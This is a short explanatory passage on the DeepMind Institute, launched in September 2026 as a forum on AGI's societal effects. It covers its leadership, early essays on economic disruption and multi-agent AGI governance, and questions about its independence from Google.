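On 16 September 2026 Google and Google DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute, a forum where their researchers and outsiders can discuss how AGI might affect society. Shane Legg, its managing editor, leads it with Manyika and Hassabis, according to *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (Curi, 2026). In their introductory essay, the three wrote that contributors would not always agree and would probably change their minds as evidence came in.

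The institute's work covers the systemic layer more than the model cards do. In one of its first essays, Julian Jacobs and Alex Imas evaluated eleven policies for managing economic disruption from AI. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) argued that AGI may arrive as a society of interacting agents rather than a single mind, and that people must learn to govern it. The 2024 report on assistants had described a similar problem on a smaller scale, in which many assistants compete for the same bookings.

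The essays may help governments and companies think about such effects, but they are not evaluations of Gemini. The DeepMind Institute describes its pieces as conversation starters, not Google's official view. Contributors can therefore disagree with the company in public, but Google doesn't have to follow their advice. The institute also does little to answer the independence objection, since two of its three leaders announced the 2025 change to the AI principles, and one of them co-wrote the essay on agents.
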